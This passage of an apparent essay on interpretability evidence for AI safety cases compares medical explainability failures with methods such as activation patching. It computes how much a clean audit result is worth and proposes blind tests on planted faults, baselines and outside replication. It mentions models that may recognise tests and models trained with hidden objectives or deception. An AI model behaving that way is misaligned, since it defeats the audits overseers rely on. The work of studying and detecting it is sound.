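*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the researchers had not corrected for this.

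The paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity did better than guessing. The correlations disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Findings that are too strong to be chance but no stronger than those from a random network are harder to detect. The paper cites examples for heat maps, sparse autoencoders and several methods that intervene on the network, so switching from one family of methods to another does not remove the problem.

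Much of the trouble has been traced to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Doctors face this when many readable models predict the same deaths, or when retrained brain-scan networks give different maps. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a similar case in mechanistic interpretability, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

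### What safety researchers can do differently

The strongest argument against applying the medical record is that safety researchers can do more than look at a picture. They can change a model's internal activity and measure the result. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on two prompts, a "clean" one that produces the behaviour of interest and a "corrupted" one that does not. They then repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activity of one component, k, with its activity from the clean run. The effect of that component is

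$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

where F measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer over another. If F rises from −2 to 1 when the researchers replace a component, Δ is 3, and the component seems to help produce the behaviour.

This is an intervention test, the kind of evidence that settled the question about markers in COVID-19 X-rays. But interventions can mislead. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model lie. If a researcher switches off one at a time, the model still lies because of the other, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that neither component causes the lying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in neural networks. Lan and colleagues add that the choice of corrupted prompt can change the result of patching,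 and the choice of F can change which components appear most important. Patching can also put the network in a state it would never normally reach, as subtracting a direction can.

Safety researchers' task is also simpler in one respect, because they can study the exact weights the developer will release. The retraining checks that undermined medical claims about a disease therefore matter less for this work, except when an explanation depends on a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

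Safety researchers also use many methods besides heat maps. The failure of Guided Backpropagation on photographs is no evidence against a linear probe or a search of the training data. The medical results should therefore lower confidence in particular heat-map methods much more than in interpretability as a whole. The main finding that carries over is that plausible explanations can be wrong, and that researchers often discovered this only after an intervention or a comparison with a random network.

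### What makes their task harder

Frontier models also pose a problem that medical auditors did not face. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, an analysis of its internals during the test may describe a state that seldom occurs outside testing.

Limited access is another obstacle. DeGrave and colleagues could rebuild COVID-19 classifiers because the designs and most of the data were public. Outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When developers grant more access, they can strongly influence what outsiders test and publish.

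The advantage of studying the released weights may also be short-lived. Developers adjust their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the method would have found a fault if there had been one. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance of a hidden fault before the analysis, c the share of faults the method catches, and a the share of sound models for which it raises a false alarm. Then

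$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden fault (p = 10%), and a method for detecting it has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Nobody knows the real numbers for a frontier model. The method raises a false alarm for 45 of the 900 sound models and gives the other 855 a clean result.

| Faults caught | Faulty models with a clean result | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
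|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% | 10% |

If a model has a 10% chance of being faulty, a clean result from a method that catches 80% of faults cuts that chance by more than three-quarters. A clean result from a method that catches 30% lowers it only to 7.6%. A method that catches 5% raises alarms equally often for faulty and sound models, so its results are uninformative. Alarms remain useful at lower detection rates than clean results do. An alarm from the method that catches 30% still raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 40%.

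A safety case could understate the risk if the developer measures the 80% catch rate on planted faults but the method catches only 30% of the faults that nobody thought to plant. The developer would report a risk of 2.3% when the real risk was 7.6%. A reviewer who considered both catch rates equally likely should use their average, 55%, which gives a risk of 5%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence and use those estimates to determine their confidence in the main claim. A mistaken catch rate would therefore distort their confidence in the main claim.

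### What a reviewer could ask for

A reviewer usually cannot learn the true catch rate, but can ask for evidence that makes a high rate more believable. The clinical record suggests six such requests, most of which researchers have already proposed. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a framework for medical AI that tests whether explanations are consistent, plausible, faithful and useful. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends covering the image regions that an explanation highlights and measuring how far the prediction drops. The table lists some of the other proposals and the main drawbacks.

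| Request | Proposals that include it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A claim stated in advance | Pesapane and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Little beyond planning |
| An intervention test | Lan and colleagues; *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* | Extra runs of the model for every part tested |
| Retraining or a second method | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Repeating the analysis several times |
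| A simple baseline | Lan and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | One more analysis, often with no extra training |
| Blind tests on planted faults | Nauta and colleagues list a version without blinding | Training many faulty models |
| Outside replication | Lan and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues | Staff time and access to the model |

Stating the claim before seeing the result prevents a developer from choosing an interpretation to fit it. In an example from Pesapane and colleagues, a model that looks for cancer already present in a mammogram should respond to a small area, but one that predicts cancer several years ahead may reasonably respond to the whole breast. Someone who sees a map of the model's response before deciding what it should show can defend either pattern. In a safety case, the developer could state in advance which internal activity should accompany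 deception, in which situations, and what result would count against the claim.

The developer should also report how the intervention compares with irrelevant changes of the same size. The marker swap in COVID-19 X-rays was convincing largely because DeGrave and colleagues compared it with swaps of random patches. More thorough tests take more computation. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* suggests removing the highlighted parts of a scan in only five to ten steps when a hospital needs a quick answer. Patching every component separately takes one run per component, and even the small image transformer tested on X-rays had 144 attention heads.

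Developers cannot afford to retrain a frontier model to check an explanation, but they can retrain a probe or a sparse autoencoder from several random starts and report whether the finding holds each time. They can also check the finding with a second method, though agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a bias, as the methods that highlighted uninformative watermarks did.

A baseline shows whether a simpler explanation would work as well. In medicine, age alone performed as well as one of the COVID-19 formulas in London, and an edge detector's output resembled some heat maps. For a language model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing the finding with results from random weights, from a model with one block of layers reset, or from a partly trained version. Random weights show whether the finding required any training, while resetting one block shows whether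 it depends on what that block learned. A random network needs no training, and the developer may already have saved partly trained versions.

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is a blind test, in which analysts receive a mixture of faulty and sound models without knowing which or how many are faulty. Nauta and colleagues list a related check, in which researchers train a model on artificial data so that they know what it should rely on. Blinding would add protection against analysts finding a fault because they expect one. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective was not blind in this way and used only one faulty model.

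One faulty model is far too few to measure a catch rate. If analysts find 8 of 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. In the illustrative example, the risk after a clean result could then be from 0.3% to 6%. If they find 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%, and the risk to between 1.5% and 3.3%. A developer could plant faults by training small additions to an existing model, which is much cheaper than training 100 models from scratch. But faults made that way may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, and planting more of them would not show whether they are.

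Outside replication would catch errors that a developer has overlooked or has no incentive to report. For small projects with public code, it need not take long. Human experts who checked projects for Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours per project. Bai and colleagues' AI system was faster, found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified, and reported 51 more that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code. A reviewer who receives only a system card is in a similar position to the AI system when it could not run the code.

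AI could reduce the work needed for replication, though a model checking another from the same developer may share its blind spots. Barrett and colleagues cite the plan to use AI to solve AI safety as one reason human understanding of safety decisions has become a pressing problem.

For a frontier model, getting access is the greater difficulty. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine model internals, training processes and company records under secure conditions. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches current best practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For published research, Lan and colleagues suggest a less demanding measure, a public platform where researchers can post replications,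 failed attempts and criticisms too short for a paper. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that already replicates interpretability and AI safety studies.

Both teams worry that such standards could become a box-ticking exercise. The worry is reasonable, because a developer could meet all six requests with an easy set of planted faults and a weak baseline. The full set makes sense when a developer cites a clean result as a reason to release a model, but demanding outside replication first would slow down researchers who use an internal finding only to decide what to test next.
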